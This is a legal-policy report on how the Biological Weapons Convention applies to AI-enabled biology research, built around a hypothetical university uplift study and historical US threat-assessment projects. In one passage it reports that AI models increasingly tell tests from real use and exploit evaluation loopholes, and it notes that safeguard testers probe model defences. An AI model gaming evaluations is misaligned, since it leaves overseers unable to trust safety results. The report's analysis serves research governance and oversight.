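# The Biological Weapons Convention and the Conduct and Publication of AI-Enabled Research

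## The Convention and the AI research it touches

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC, or the Convention) is a treaty in which states promise never to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or retain biological and toxin weapons. It opened for signature in London, Moscow and Washington on 10 April 1972 and took effect on 26 March 1975. According to the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), it was the first multilateral disarmament treaty to ban an entire category of weapons of mass destruction. It now has 189 States Parties (countries bound by the treaty), and four more states have signed but not ratified it. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 had banned only the use of such weapons, so a government could still stockpile them without breaking it.

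The Convention's drafters were thinking of germ cultures, toxins and munitions. Half a century later, their wording also matters to researchers who study whether artificial intelligence helps with work on pathogens and want to publish their findings, though they may never handle a pathogen themselves. The treaty does not mention software or contain the word "research". The word "information" appears once, in an article where states promise to exchange it.

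### What the treaty requires

The Convention has fifteen articles and, with its preamble, fills three pages in the copy hosted by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a US nonprofit (*BTWC Text*). Six of the articles bear on AI research.

- **Article I.** Each State Party undertakes never to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or retain biological agents or toxins of types and in quantities that have no peaceful justification, or weapons, equipment and means of delivery designed to use them for hostile purposes or in armed conflict.
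- **Article III.** Each State Party undertakes not to transfer any of these things to any recipient whatsoever, and not to assist, encourage or induce any state, group of states or international organisation to make or acquire them.
- **Article IV.** Each State Party must take the measures needed to prohibit and prevent the same activities on its territory and anywhere under its jurisdiction or control.
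- **Article V.** States Parties undertake to consult one another and to cooperate in solving problems that arise in applying the Convention.
- **Article VI.** A State Party that finds another in breach may complain to the United Nations Security Council, and every State Party must cooperate with an investigation that the Council opens.
- **Article X.** States Parties undertake to facilitate, and have the right to join in, the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and scientific information for the peaceful use of biological agents and toxins.

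Article I does not list forbidden germs. It prohibits biological agents according to their purpose, type and quantity, a rule known as the general purpose criterion. Summaries blur the wording of Article III. In UNODA's one-line version, states promise not to assist "anyone", but the treaty prohibits assistance to states, groups of states and international organisations, and uses "any recipient whatsoever" only for transfers. A researcher who asks whether a published paper could count as assistance should therefore start from the treaty text.

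These duties all fall on states. Universities, companies and doctoral students are not parties to the Convention and cannot breach it under international law. It applies to them through the national measures that Article IV requires states to take.

The Convention also has no inspectorate. Revill, Borrie and colleagues (2021) write in *Preparing for Success at the Ninth Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention Review*, a guide from the United Nations' disarmament research institute, that unlike the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, it has no permanent structure and no legally binding verification. Its secretariat, the Implementation Support Unit, had a staff of three when they wrote, and would cease to exist unless the States Parties agreed to renew its mandate. In 2022 they renewed it to 2027 and added one post. Governments tried to negotiate a verification protocol from 1995 to 2001,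 but the United States ended the attempt because it considered the provisions ineffective, as Mackby (2017) recounts in *Disputes Mire BWC Review Conference*. In December 2026 António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, told a meeting in Geneva that the Convention still provides no way to verify compliance, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026).

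No international office reviews research projects in advance for compliance with the Convention, so a research team, its university and its government have to interpret the treaty themselves.

### How its meaning is settled

Lawyers interpret treaties using the rules in the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. Article 31 requires them to interpret a treaty in good faith, giving its words their ordinary meaning in their context and in light of the treaty's object and purpose. The Vienna Convention covers only treaties concluded after it took effect in 1980, so it does not govern the BWC directly. However, international courts regard its rules of interpretation as customary law, which binds states anyway.

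The ordinary meaning of the BWC comes from its English, French, Russian, Spanish and Chinese texts, which have equal authority. The context is the rest of the treaty, including the preamble. The preamble is also the main source for the treaty's purpose, because in it the States Parties declare themselves determined "to exclude completely the possibility" of biological agents and toxins being used as weapons. That aim favours a broad reading of the prohibitions. Article X, as context, favours a narrower one, because a ban broad enough to prevent ordinary biology would conflict with the promise to exchange materials and knowledge. The Vienna rules do not rank purpose and context, so an interpreter weighs both together with the words, and two competent lawyers can reach different conclusions.

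Agreements that the parties reach later also affect how the Convention is interpreted. Article XII provides for a Review Conference, where the States Parties review the operation of the Convention, and they have held one about every five years. When they agree by consensus on how to read an article, they record an "additional understanding". According to a definition quoted by Revill and colleagues, such an understanding either "interprets, defines or elaborates the meaning or scope" of a provision or gives guidance on implementing it.

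Article I forbids states to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or retain biological weapons, but does not mention their use. The 2011 BWC Review Conference reaffirmed that any use inconsistent with peaceful purposes is "effectively a violation of Article I". This reading is easy to defend, since nobody can use a weapon without first having acquired or kept it. The same conference confirmed that Article I also covers new discoveries and techniques, whether they come from biology or from "other fields of science relevant to the Convention". That wording is broad enough to include computer science, but it does not specify what Article I would require of a computer scientist.

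The International Law Commission (2018), the UN body of jurists that codifies international law, distinguishes later agreements about interpretation, which are "not binding as such", from amendments. An amendment to the BWC must go through Article XI and binds only the states that accept it. But the Commission also observes that states and courts give the parties wide room to interpret their own treaty, sometimes beyond the ordinary meaning of its terms, and hesitate to call the result an amendment. An additional understanding reached by consensus is therefore strong evidence of what an article means, and a government that joined it would have trouble arguing the opposite later.

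Much of what Review Conferences adopt does not interpret the Convention. When the 2011 conference "notes the value" of codes of conduct for scientists, it recommends a practice without saying what Article IV strictly requires. The Vienna rule also refers to agreement between the parties, and not all of them attend Review Conferences; 137 States Parties took part in 2022. A state that stayed away and never objected has probably acquiesced, but this is open to argument.

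The 2022 conference produced no new interpretations of the Convention. The United Nations' *Final Document of the Ninth Review Conference* (2022) records that a committee of all participants reviewed the treaty article by article over eleven meetings and could not reach consensus. On the last day, 16 December, delegations also failed to agree on a draft Final Declaration. They adopted a procedural report and a set of decisions, including one to create a Working Group to propose ways of strengthening the Convention. Richard Guthrie, who reported on the conference from Geneva, writes in CBW Events' *The Final Document of the Review Conference and some reflections* (2023) that the president announced that the article-by-article review had been dropped, along with the Solemn Declaration, the political statement that normally goes with it. Guthrie points to the sharp divergence over Articles V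 and VI that followed Russian allegations about US-funded laboratories in Ukraine, and doubts that delegations could have agreed on Article VI at all. An endorsement of the Tianjin Guidelines, a set of principles for scientists' codes of conduct, was also dropped despite broad support.

For anyone trying to work out what Article I or Article III covers, the missing review matters more than the loss of the Solemn Declaration. Guthrie thinks the loss of the declaration is perhaps more important, which may be right for diplomacy.

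The earlier understandings still stand, because they carry no expiry date and the 2022 document withdraws none of them. The Fifth Review Conference, which ended in 2002, also failed to agree on an article-by-article review, and later conferences resumed the practice. The last agreed readings date from 2016, and Mackby reports that the 2016 document "essentially echoed" the one from 2011. In 2026, the agreed language is therefore largely fifteen years old and predates every large language model. The next chance to update it is the Tenth Review Conference, due in 2027. The States Parties had not yet set its dates when CBW Events (2026) reported on the 2026 meetings.

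The States Parties have neither approved nor condemned AI research by staying silent on it. Article XII requires Review Conferences to take new scientific and technological developments into account, but Revill and colleagues, drawing on their experience of four of these conferences, conclude that the States Parties have never really carried out a systematic, in-depth review of the science at any of them.

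### The research at issue

AI companies already make decisions based on this research. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis written with guidance from more than 100 experts, states that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 after pre-release tests were unable to rule out that the models could meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

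Much of the work measures what language models can help with. The cheaper method is a written test, in which researchers ask the model questions about biology and score its answers. This shows what the model can state but not whether a person could use the answers, since laboratory work depends heavily on manual skill and on noticing when something has gone wrong. An uplift study tests this directly. Researchers give people a task, let only some of them use an AI system, and measure the difference in performance between the two groups, which is called the uplift. Such studies are slow and expensive, and for ethical and safety reasons the task has to be a harmless stand-in for the dangerous one, so the result always needs some extrapolation.

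Other researchers build biological design tools, which are AI models trained on biological data, such as protein or genome sequences, that predict or propose new biological structures. This work creates a capability, usually for medicine or basic biology, that could be misused because a tool that can propose a useful protein may also be able to propose a harmful one.

Developers safeguard models by training them to refuse dangerous requests, filtering conversations, or removing hazardous material from the training data. Safeguard testers then try to get past these defences. Their findings are awkward to publish because a detailed account of how a safeguard failed can show readers how to defeat it, but a score alone may not persuade anyone. Bengio and colleagues note that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. This gives other scientists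 good reason to ask for the full record.

A project of any of these kinds can produce several things to publish, and each gives outsiders something different. A paper usually gives methods and aggregate results, such as the number of participants and the difference between groups. Test questions show what the researchers consider dangerous to know, and an answer key supplies that knowledge. Transcripts contain the model's full answers to users, including any it should have refused to give. Data may be only participants' scores, or it may be the biological sequences used to train a design tool. Code lets others repeat the test or rebuild the tool. Model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, give outsiders the most. Anyone who has them can run the model privately and alter it, including by training it not to refuse requests, and the researchers cannot recall the weights once people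 have downloaded them.

### The example project

This report applies each legal rule to a hypothetical case. A team at a university in a State Party wants to know whether a language model makes novices more capable in the laboratory. A government AI institute partly funds the study. The team recruits people without laboratory training and asks them to carry out routine work with a virus that is harmless to humans, animals and plants. Some participants have help from the model and others do not, and the team compares their results.

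The same team also scores the model on written questions about dangerous pathogens. This part of the project involves only text. The team holds none of the pathogens, and nobody in the project works with them. For comparison, the researchers have fine-tuned a model (trained an existing model further) on biological literature, and they keep a copy of its weights.

When the work is finished, the researchers want to publish the paper, the questions, the transcripts of both parts of the study and the weights of the fine-tuned model. They want to do this for ordinary scientific reasons, so that others can check the result and build on it. So far they have released nothing, and the only biological agent they possess is the harmless virus.

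## What makes something a biological weapon under Article I

Something can be a biological weapon under either of Article I's two numbered clauses. The first covers biological agents and toxins, and the second covers weapons, equipment and means of delivery. The words "never in any circumstances" apply to both bans, so a State Party cannot use war or retaliation as an excuse.

### Two clauses with different tests

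The agents clause opens with "microbial or other biological agents, or toxins", terms the Convention does not define. In ordinary usage, a biological agent is an organism or a virus, and a toxin is a poison made by a living thing. The word "other" extends the clause beyond microbes, but States Parties disagree about how far. In 1996 Cuba accused the United States of spreading a crop pest, the insect *Thrips palmi*, from an aircraft. *The INTENT Framework*, by Bijl, Cürük and Ding, recounts that Denmark and the Netherlands said in later BWC meetings that the Convention does not cover insects.

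The clause prohibits only agents and toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for peaceful purposes, such as preventing disease or protecting people against it. The holder needs a good reason for both the type and the amount. A vaccine laboratory can justify a few vials of a dangerous bacterium, but it would struggle to justify a tankful. Lawyers call this test the general purpose criterion, although the term does not appear in the treaty.

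The treaty's definition uses the word "justification", though Bijl and colleagues, like many writers, call it "intent-based". Justification differs slightly from intent because outsiders can check it against the material, whereas intent is in the holder's mind. A state that holds a large stock of toxin and can give no peaceful reason for it is in breach, even if nobody can prove a plan to use it.

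The Lieber Institute's *Biological Weapons* explains that Article I also bans hardware because an agent alone is rarely enough for an attack. The ban covers equipment "designed to use such agents or toxins" for hostile purposes or in armed conflict. An agent is unlawful unless someone has a peaceful reason for it, but equipment is unlawful only if someone designed it for a prohibited use. A state may therefore own fermenters, freeze-dryers and crop sprayers without explaining why, even though all of them could serve a weapons programme.

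The verb "use" narrows the equipment clause further. A spray tank built to release a pathogen uses it, but a fermenter makes the pathogen and does not obviously "use" it in the treaty's sense. This distinction hardly matters for physical weapons, because a state that runs the fermenter to fill the tank is already producing a prohibited agent, but it matters a good deal for software.

### Artificial agents, components and toxins

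The States Parties declared in the *Final Document of the Seventh Review Conference* (2011) that Article I covers all agents and toxins, "naturally or artificially created or altered", together with "their components", whether they affect humans, animals or plants. This rules out a narrow reading of Article I in which "whatever their origin or method of production" applies only to toxins, the word it directly follows, and not to microbes. A laboratory still needs a peaceful justification, such as vaccine research, to hold a gene from a dangerous virus.

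In *The Biological Weapons Convention in the Age of Synthetic Nucleic Acids*, Alexanian, Berman and colleagues (2026) build on this understanding to argue that Article I covers DNA and RNA made to order by machine. Besides the text and the preamble, they rely on evolutionary interpretation, the principle that some treaty terms are so general that their application must change with circumstances. They add that international law is neutral between technologies unless a treaty excludes one, and cite the International Court of Justice, which held in 1996 that the law on the use of force applies to all weapons, whatever their technology. Their conclusion is hard to dispute for DNA, which is a physical substance and a component of many agents.

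Toxins also fall under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which defines a toxic chemical as any chemical that can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals by acting on their life processes. A toxin that harms only plants is outside this definition, but the States Parties read Article I in 2011 as covering it. Between 2011 and 2013, a working group at the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which administers the chemical treaty, considered toxins made by biological means. It concluded that "production by synthesis" should cover any process designed to form a chemical substance, which Alexanian and colleagues take to include nucleic acid synthesis.

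A team that designs a new protein toxin with AI and then makes it must therefore comply with both the Biological Weapons Convention and the Chemical Weapons Convention, the latter of which has inspectors. This is a realistic case. Sundaram, who works on biosecurity at the University of Cambridge, points out that one of the earliest warnings about AI in biotechnology concerned chemical weapons.

### Whether using AI makes a difference

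Sundaram argues that the use of AI is "immaterial" to whether either Convention applies, because Article I covers agents according to their purpose, type and quantity, regardless of how they were made. A pathogen designed with AI would therefore have the same legal status as one that a biologist bred by hand. The treaty's wording and the 2011 understanding support this reading of Article I, and Bijl and colleagues reach the same conclusion about AI-designed pathogens, automated laboratories and language models that make weapons work easier.

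The argument is sound, but it assumes that somebody ends up with a biological agent, and much AI research ends with a file. Giordano (2025), in *Biotechnologies and the Treaty Gap*, an essay from the US National Defense University, objects that the Convention can condemn harmful products and outcomes while "remaining silent about the up-range activities that enable them". Giordano thinks a modern weapon may be a "workflow of data and design tools", joined to DNA synthesis and repeated experiments, with no single object for a treaty to ban. Sundaram's point concerns how an agent came about, so it does not answer Giordano's objection about the stage before any agent exists.

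### Whether a file can be a weapon

The files in question are mostly written laboratory protocols, model weights, and sequence files, which spell out the genetic code of an organism or toxin. They would be prohibited objects under Article I only if they counted as agents, components or equipment.

The main objection to calling a digital sequence file an agent is the wording of Article I. An agent acts on a living body, and a file cannot infect or poison anyone. Nor does a file have a "quantity" in any useful sense, because one copy is as useful as a thousand. The argument for including files is that machines can turn them into DNA. If Article I covers the DNA of a dangerous virus, and a customer can order that DNA by sending a file, then a treaty meant to exclude biological weapons "completely" should arguably cover the file too. This argument also overstates how easily a file becomes a weapon,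 since Sundaram describes the move from digital design to physical reality as "a significant pinch point".

The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *Biological weapons and health security threats* describes biological weapons as bacteria, viruses or toxins that people spread through a delivery mechanism. This is narrower than Article I, which prohibits an agent that has no peaceful justification even if no one has built a way to deliver it, but both descriptions center on a physical agent.

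The drafters listed information separately from equipment and materials in Article X but did not mention it in Article I, which also counts against the broad reading. A supporter of that reading could answer that the meaning of general terms evolves. But Alexanian and colleagues apply that principle to new ways of making agents, whereas calling a text an agent would change what the word "agent" means.

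The word "component" offers a stronger basis for treating a genome sequence as covered by Article I, because the 2011 understanding added it without defining it. A genome is a component of a virus, and its sequence distinguishes it from other genomes. But the virus contains the molecule itself, and a written sequence only describes that molecule. National practice also focuses on molecules. Alexanian and colleagues found that every state they knew to host DNA synthesis companies includes nucleic acids in its export control lists, while domestic control lists often name only whole pathogens. The main US domestic list covers viral nucleic acids only if they can produce an infectious form of a listed virus. National lists do not define Article I, but if many governments do not control the DNA itself domestically, they are unlikely to have all agreed to treat its description as a component.

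Software most plausibly falls under Article I as "equipment". Much modern hardware does not work without code, so a program written to steer a drone and release a pathogen is part of a means of delivery on any sensible reading. A standalone model is a harder case. The argument for including it is that people commonly call software a tool, and a model built to design pathogens could contribute more to an attack than a spray tank. But the clause covers equipment designed to *use* agents, and such a model helps someone make them. Article X also mentions information separately from equipment, which weakens the case for treating a model as equipment. The 2011 reference to "other fields of science" does not remove either difficulty, because it does not add software to the things that Article I prohibits. A written protocol is even less likely to count as equipment, since it resembles a textbook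 more than a machine.

On the better reading, information alone is neither an agent nor a component, and software counts as equipment only when someone makes it to release or deliver an agent. The agreed understandings do not settle the point, and a government that gave more weight to the preamble could defend a broader view in good faith.

If a set of model weights were a biological weapon, no State Party could keep it, and Article III would forbid transferring it to anyone. Even if the weights are not a weapon, a state can still be in breach through its conduct, because creating them may be a step in *developing* one. Files can also be evidence. A plan for spreading a bacterium, found beside a culture of it, would strongly suggest that the culture has no peaceful justification.

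### Four cases

If a biological design tool writes the genome of a new virus but nobody makes the virus, the agents clause does not apply because no agent exists. The written genome is not equipment either. If someone orders the DNA, the molecule may be a component, and whoever holds it needs a peaceful reason for having it. The holder could not use the fact that the virus never existed in nature as a defence.

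A general language model with knowledge of virology falls outside the equipment clause, however capable it is, because its developer did not design it for hostile purposes. AI companies judge a model by its capability instead when they add safeguards because tests cannot rule out that it would help a novice make a biological weapon. A model can therefore be too dangerous to release without safeguards even though it is not a weapon under Article I.

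A model that a military programme trains for an attack is built for a hostile purpose from the start. If the model plans or controls the release of a pathogen, the phrase "designed to use" fits it fairly well. If it only designs the pathogen, the phrase fits badly, and the case against the state would rest on development of the agent. Either way, the purpose might be hard to prove, because the same training data could serve a defensive study. Investigators would probably learn more from the programme's orders, budgets and correspondence than from the model's weights.

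An automated laboratory is clearly equipment, but there can be doubt about whether it was designed for hostile purposes. A company that builds one for drug discovery has not designed it for such purposes, even if the same robots could grow a weapon. Giordano asks when such platforms stop being peaceful research and become "weapon capacity-building". Article I sets no threshold for capacity. It applies to the agents the laboratory makes, so a single run that produces an unjustified agent can put the state in breach, even though the robots remain lawful.

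### The loophole in "no justification"

Raxter (2021), in *A Dangerous Loophole*, finds a weakness in the agents clause. The clause bans only acquisitions with "no justification", so a state can argue that any justification, however minor, takes an acquisition outside the ban. On this reading almost any pathogen research is lawful, since nearly all of it could teach something about disease.

A claimed peaceful purpose can serve as a pretext for holding an agent or toxin, but Article I limits this by requiring a justification for the type and quantity together. A minor purpose justifies only a small amount, so a test that needs a gram of toxin does not justify a kilogram. The duty to interpret treaties in good faith also counts against implausible excuses. The pretext works best where small amounts are enough, as they are in most laboratory research. It would work even better for sequence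 files if they counted as agents, because their owner could nearly always point to vaccine design or the screening of DNA orders, and the quantity test would set no limit. Extending "agent" to cover information would therefore achieve less than its supporters might hope.

Raxter argues that the meaning of Article I has changed. The article surveys how states in each region regulate laboratory safety and security, and argues that this practice, together with an evolutionary reading of the treaty, has produced a stricter rule for dangerous research. The survey shows that many governments regulate such work, but it is less clear that they do so because they think Article I requires it. They may simply want to prevent accidents. For some regions with little research of this kind, Raxter relies partly on the absence of recorded objections. Raxter acknowledges that the International Law Commission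 does not accept that practice can modify a treaty. The article sets aside the distinction between reinterpreting a treaty and modifying it because both change what states must do, but a government accused of breaking the stricter rule would insist on that distinction.

### Proposals to change or clarify the definition

In a 2025 competition, the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) asked students and early-career professionals how to define biological weapons today. Entrants came from 19 countries, according to NTI's *Introducing the Winners of the 2025 Next Generation for Biosecurity Competition*. The papers offer worked-out wording to test, though they are not government proposals and have no legal weight.

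In *Redefining Biological Weapons*, Borkar, Kumar and Connors (2025) want the States Parties to affirm a wider definition. "Agent" would include organisms that damage materials essential to society, such as engineered bacteria that corrode pipelines. The equipment clause, which now covers only equipment designed to "use" an agent, would include "digital systems, computer code" designed to enable an agent's production or use for hostile purposes. The clause would therefore cover a model trained to design a pathogen for an attack, but not a general model, because the system must still be designed for hostile purposes.

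Some of the gaps that Borkar and colleagues describe are doubtful. In one of their examples, a hacker alters an order at a DNA company so that its machine makes a toxin sequence. They say that current oversight does not cover this digital origin, but Article I applies to toxins however they are produced. Their draft also covers code designed to disrupt the supply of a "critical biological commodity", so malicious software that stopped a vaccine factory for hostile purposes would be a biological weapon even though it involved no harmful agent. They suggest a Review Conference as one place to adopt the text, but states that disliked it could reply that so much new wording is an amendment and has to go through the procedure in Article XI.

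Bijl and colleagues would keep the definition as it is because, in their view, it already covers new technology. They see the problem as one of proof, since nobody can prove intent. They propose grading biological facilities on four indicators: technical risk, executive oversight, negligence and transparency. The average score would place a facility in one of four tiers, and the worst tier could justify a formal investigation. The scheme uses missing safety and security measures as a proxy for intent, so a careless laboratory would score much like a hostile one. They acknowledge that combining safety with security can blur this distinction. The transparency indicator also poses a problem for AI research, because it counts hidden protocols against a facility, and people who test AI safeguards may withhold details to prevent misuse.

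Giordano suggests a middle course, a "living" annex to the Convention that States Parties would update on a schedule. It would contain a shared vocabulary for new techniques and signs of suspicious activity based on process and scale. An annex could specify when, if ever, a design tool counts as equipment. It would need the kind of agreement that States Parties failed to reach in 2022.

### The virus and the files in the example project

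The agents clause applies to the university team's virus because even a harmless virus is a biological agent. The team easily complies with the clause because it uses an ordinary laboratory virus, in the amounts that routine exercises need, to find out whether a language model helps novices. The benches and instruments are standard and were not designed for hostile purposes.

The questions about dangerous pathogens and the transcripts are text. On the better reading of Article I, they are not agents, components or equipment. The team holds none of the pathogens described in them, so there is no unjustified stock for the text to be evidence about.

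The weights of the fine-tuned model come closest to being covered, because software can arguably count as equipment under Article I. They are still not covered, because the researchers trained the model on biological literature to make a comparison, with no hostile purpose, and the model neither releases nor delivers anything. The wider definition that Borkar and colleagues propose would not cover the weights either, since it also requires design for a hostile purpose. If the team ordered DNA to check one of the model's answers about a dangerous pathogen, it would hold a physical component and would need a peaceful justification for that particular sequence and amount.

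## Whether the ban on development reaches research and threat assessment

Article I bans the development of both agents and equipment, but it does not define where research ends and development begins. This ambiguity matters most for threat assessment, in which a government builds or simulates an offensive capability to learn how dangerous it is and how to defend against it. In many tests of AI models, the tester similarly tries to bring out a dangerous ability in order to measure it.

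### How the word "research" fell out of the treaty

The drafters had the option of banning research. Britain proposed such a ban in August 1968, in a working paper for the disarmament talks in Geneva. The paper also called for civil health authorities to have access to any research that might lead to allegations, and for such work to be open to international investigation. Britain's draft treaty of 10 July 1969 kept the ban. Each party would promise not to produce or acquire biological weapons and, in a separate paragraph, "not to conduct, assist or permit research aimed at production" of them.

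Leitenberg's *The Question of Offensive/Defensive Distinctions in Biological Weapons Related Research* says that the American and Soviet diplomats who drafted the final text left out the word "research", but gives no reason for the change. On 5 August 1971 the United States submitted a draft, and the Soviet Union and six allies submitted an identical one, according to a note in the Office of the Historian's *Foreign Relations, 1969-1976, Volume E-2, Documents on Arms Control, 1969-1972*. That November the British minister Joseph Godber told Parliament that the negotiated text stemmed from a Soviet redraft but covered "much the same ground" as Britain's original (Hansard, 1971).

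The British draft's main paragraph prohibited production and acquisition, but not development. The final text prohibits development but has no research clause. The drafters may have dropped research because they did not want to limit it, or because they thought "develop" already covered the research that mattered. Godber's remark fits the second explanation, though a minister defending a compromise had reason to play down what Britain had given up. Goldblat (1997) suggests in *The Biological Weapons Convention* that the motive was practical, because civilian research is hard to tell apart from military research, whether defensive or offensive.

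Under the Vienna rules, an interpreter may use drafting history only as a supplementary aid, to confirm a meaning or to settle one that the text leaves ambiguous. "Develop" is ambiguous enough to justify consulting the history, but the history resolves little of the ambiguity.

### Two readings of "develop"

On the permissive reading, the ban on development does not cover research. Goldblat writes that the Convention contains no provisions restricting biological research. Research is not among the five activities named in Article I, and the negotiators removed a clause that would have added it. Science policy also separates research from development. The US National Science Foundation, in a definition that Leitenberg quotes, describes development as the systematic use of research knowledge to produce useful materials, devices or methods, including the design of prototypes. Under this reading,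 a state could study how to make a pathogen more dangerous without breaching the Convention until it began turning the results into an agent or a device.

Under the stricter reading, research with a hostile aim is the first stage of development, so someone who works out how to make a weapon in order to have one is already developing it, even if the work is budgeted as research. The preamble's aim of excluding biological weapons "completely" supports this reading, and Goldblat accepts that a country can develop warfare agents in research facilities.

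An agreed understanding from the Third Review Conference in 1991 also supports the stricter reading. The conference noted that experiments releasing harmful pathogens or toxins into the open air are inconsistent with Article I if they have no peaceful justification. The University of Bradford's teaching slides, *Development of the BTWC* (2024), quote the passage. An experiment is research in any ordinary sense, so the States Parties evidently did not think that calling work "research" took it outside the article. They would have had little reason to mention experiments if the breach lay in possessing the pathogen, as a defender of the permissive reading could argue.

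The Bradford slides also quote a proposal by the scholar Nicholas Sims that the Fifth Review Conference return to the British wording. Sims wanted the parties to declare research and development so closely related that the same condition must constrain both. He conceded that it would still be unclear when a line of research crossed the threshold, but said the burden of proof would shift to the researcher. The conference did not adopt the proposal. Although the proposal supports restricting research, it also arguably implies that no such rule is in force, since the parties would need to restore it.

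The two readings disagree about the early stage of a hostile project. Under both, the ban on development covers only the agents and equipment that Article I describes, so it does not reach research that is not directed towards any of them, and a state that starts building a prototype weapon is in breach. For the early stage, the stricter reading seems better, because otherwise a government could lawfully do most of the intellectual work for a weapon. Its drawback is that the legality of early work then depends almost entirely on purpose.

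### Why intent became the test, and why it is circular

Purpose became the dividing line between offensive and defensive research because both can use the same laboratory methods. Leitenberg collects cases in which scientists used the same genetic techniques in the Soviet weapons programme, in British and American defence laboratories, and in civilian medicine. In 1984 Richard Falk, an international lawyer, objected that only intent separated offensive from defensive research, which both invited and concealed abuse. Tom Dashiell, a Pentagon official, replied that a better definition would be "extremely difficult – if not impossible – to develop".

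In a 1970 study for SIPRI, Leitenberg had reached much the same conclusion as Dashiell, but later judged that the conclusion's circularity "significantly undercut its value". An observer who cannot tell whether an experiment is offensive looks at the national programme around it, but judges that programme largely by its experiments or by prior suspicion. Whether the observer finds offensive work or vaccine research then depends on whether they already trust the government.

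Attempts to judge whether research is offensive have led to mistakes. In 2001 the Sunshine Project, a campaign group in Germany, accused the German armed forces' medical laboratories of offensive work, partly because one of their bacterial strains was resistant to antibiotics. The resistance genes were routine research markers, already in the strain when it came from a Swedish laboratory. Earlier, Charles Piller and Keith Yamamoto reviewed 329 Pentagon-funded biotechnology projects from 1980 to 1986 and picked out 86 that seemed most explicitly offensive. Leitenberg repeatedly asked for their criteria but could not obtain a detailed account.

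Evidence from outside the laboratory can help show what a programme is for. United Nations inspectors in Iraq disagreed for years about Al-Hakam, a fortified desert plant that Iraq said made animal feed. They eventually identified it as a weapons factory by combining many pieces of evidence, including Iraq's persistent lies about its equipment. But Iraq had gone far beyond research, and a programme that consists only of experiments, or only of models and documents, leaves much less for an outsider to find.

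### The American directive of 1969

The United States adopted its own position on this question before the Convention existed. In late October 1969, officials reviewing its policy asked for a clearer distinction between offensive and defensive research and development, according to a summary of the minutes in the Office of the Historian's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*. According to the staff study that followed, which Leitenberg quotes, even a purely defensive programme would need some offensive work. The study classed mass production, weaponisation and the standardisation of new weapons as offensive.

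The National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969), or NSDM 35, signed by Henry Kissinger, set out President Nixon's decision of 25 November. The United States renounced biological warfare and confined its programmes to research and development "for defensive purposes". This did not preclude research into those offensive aspects of biological agents "necessary to determine what defensive measures are required". The word "necessary" limits such research, but the memorandum did not specify who should apply that limit or which kinds of research would meet it.

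NSDM 35 is a weak guide to interpreting the treaty. It set out one government's policy more than two years before the Convention opened for signature, and it was classified top secret, so other negotiators could not have relied on it. It endorsed the principles of the British draft but left specific provisions for later advice, so it took no position on the proposed research ban. It does show that one of the two main drafters already had a reason to keep that ban out of the treaty.

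Later American statements were narrower. A White House memorandum of December 1975 listed the activities the Convention allowed, among them "vulnerability studies" and the testing of protective equipment. Tucker points out in *Biological Threat Assessment* that the list did not include creating novel pathogens or weaponisation techniques. In 1989 Colonel David Huxsoll, who commanded the US Army's infectious disease institute, told the Senate that vaccine and weapons research share an early stage and then diverge. He classed work to make agents more virulent, more stable or easier to spread as prohibited. One officer's testimony cannot bind the other States Parties. Leitenberg notes, however, that the Defense Department would have had to clear it, so it is awkward for a government whose later projects included such work.

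### Clear Vision, Bacchus and Jefferson

On 4 September 2001, *The New York Times* revealed three secret American threat-assessment projects. The George W. Bush administration said all three complied with the Convention because their intent was defensive. In *United States biodefense, international law, and the problem of intent*, Enemark tests each project against the wording of Article I and cautions that the public details appear to come from a single group of journalists.

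In Clear Vision, a project that ran from 1997 to 2000 under a Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) contract, the Battelle institute built a copy of a Soviet bomblet, a small bomb for scattering bacteria. It filled the copy with harmless substitutes and tested how it spread them. Small amounts of a harmless microbe for a test are easy to justify under the convention's agents clause, but the bomblet itself raises a difficulty under the equipment clause. Government lawyers disagreed before the tests began, and officials approved the project over the objections of a State Department legal adviser.

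Defenders of Battelle's work argued that a device built to study a threat is not meant for hostile use. They can point to the words "for hostile purposes" in the equipment clause, and say that Battelle designed its copy for a wind tunnel. Critics answer that "designed" refers to how a device is engineered, whatever its owner intends. In Enemark's example, a rifle used to stir paint is still designed to fire bullets. The exception for peaceful purposes appears in the agents clause but not the equipment clause. James Leonard, who led the American negotiators, has said that the Convention was never meant to legitimise building delivery devices for defence, since states could then make every component of a weapon in the name of defence.

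An earlier American position also supports the critics. When Switzerland reserved the right to decide which equipment the Convention covers, the United States objected. According to Goldblat, it argued that the ban covers items whose design shows that they could be used only for the prohibited purpose, or that they were intended to be capable of serving it. A working copy of a Soviet bomblet seems to meet that description. The critics have the better argument on Clear Vision, though no international body has ruled on it.

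In 1999 and 2000, Project Bacchus tested whether someone could buy commercial equipment and assemble a small anthrax plant without any government noticing. The Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency built the plant and made about two pounds of harmless substitute bacteria, an amount that fitted the purpose of the test. But Enemark calls the project's legality "at best questionable", because the finished plant lacked only a dangerous microbe and might count as equipment designed for hostile use. That objection is weaker than the one against Clear Vision. The plant made bacteria but did not release them, so the words "designed to use" fit it poorly. Its parts had also been designed by ordinary suppliers for ordinary customers.

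Jefferson was a Defense Intelligence Agency project to reproduce a modified anthrax strain that Russian scientists had already described in a journal, and to test whether the American vaccine protected against it. It involved no delivery device, so only the agents clause applies. Enemark thinks the fairer view is that a very small amount, made to prepare against a known threat, has a protective purpose, though one can argue that a strain able to defeat a vaccine is of a type that no peaceful purpose could justify in any quantity. According to Leitenberg, the US Army's infectious disease institute had earlier declined to repeat the Soviet-era work because it might infringe the Convention.

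Accounts differ on how far Project Jefferson got. Tucker describes it as a plan, Enemark writes as though the strain existed, and Leitenberg dates the Pentagon's final approval to October 2001. If nobody had yet made the strain, the only legal question at that stage was whether planning to make it counted as development.

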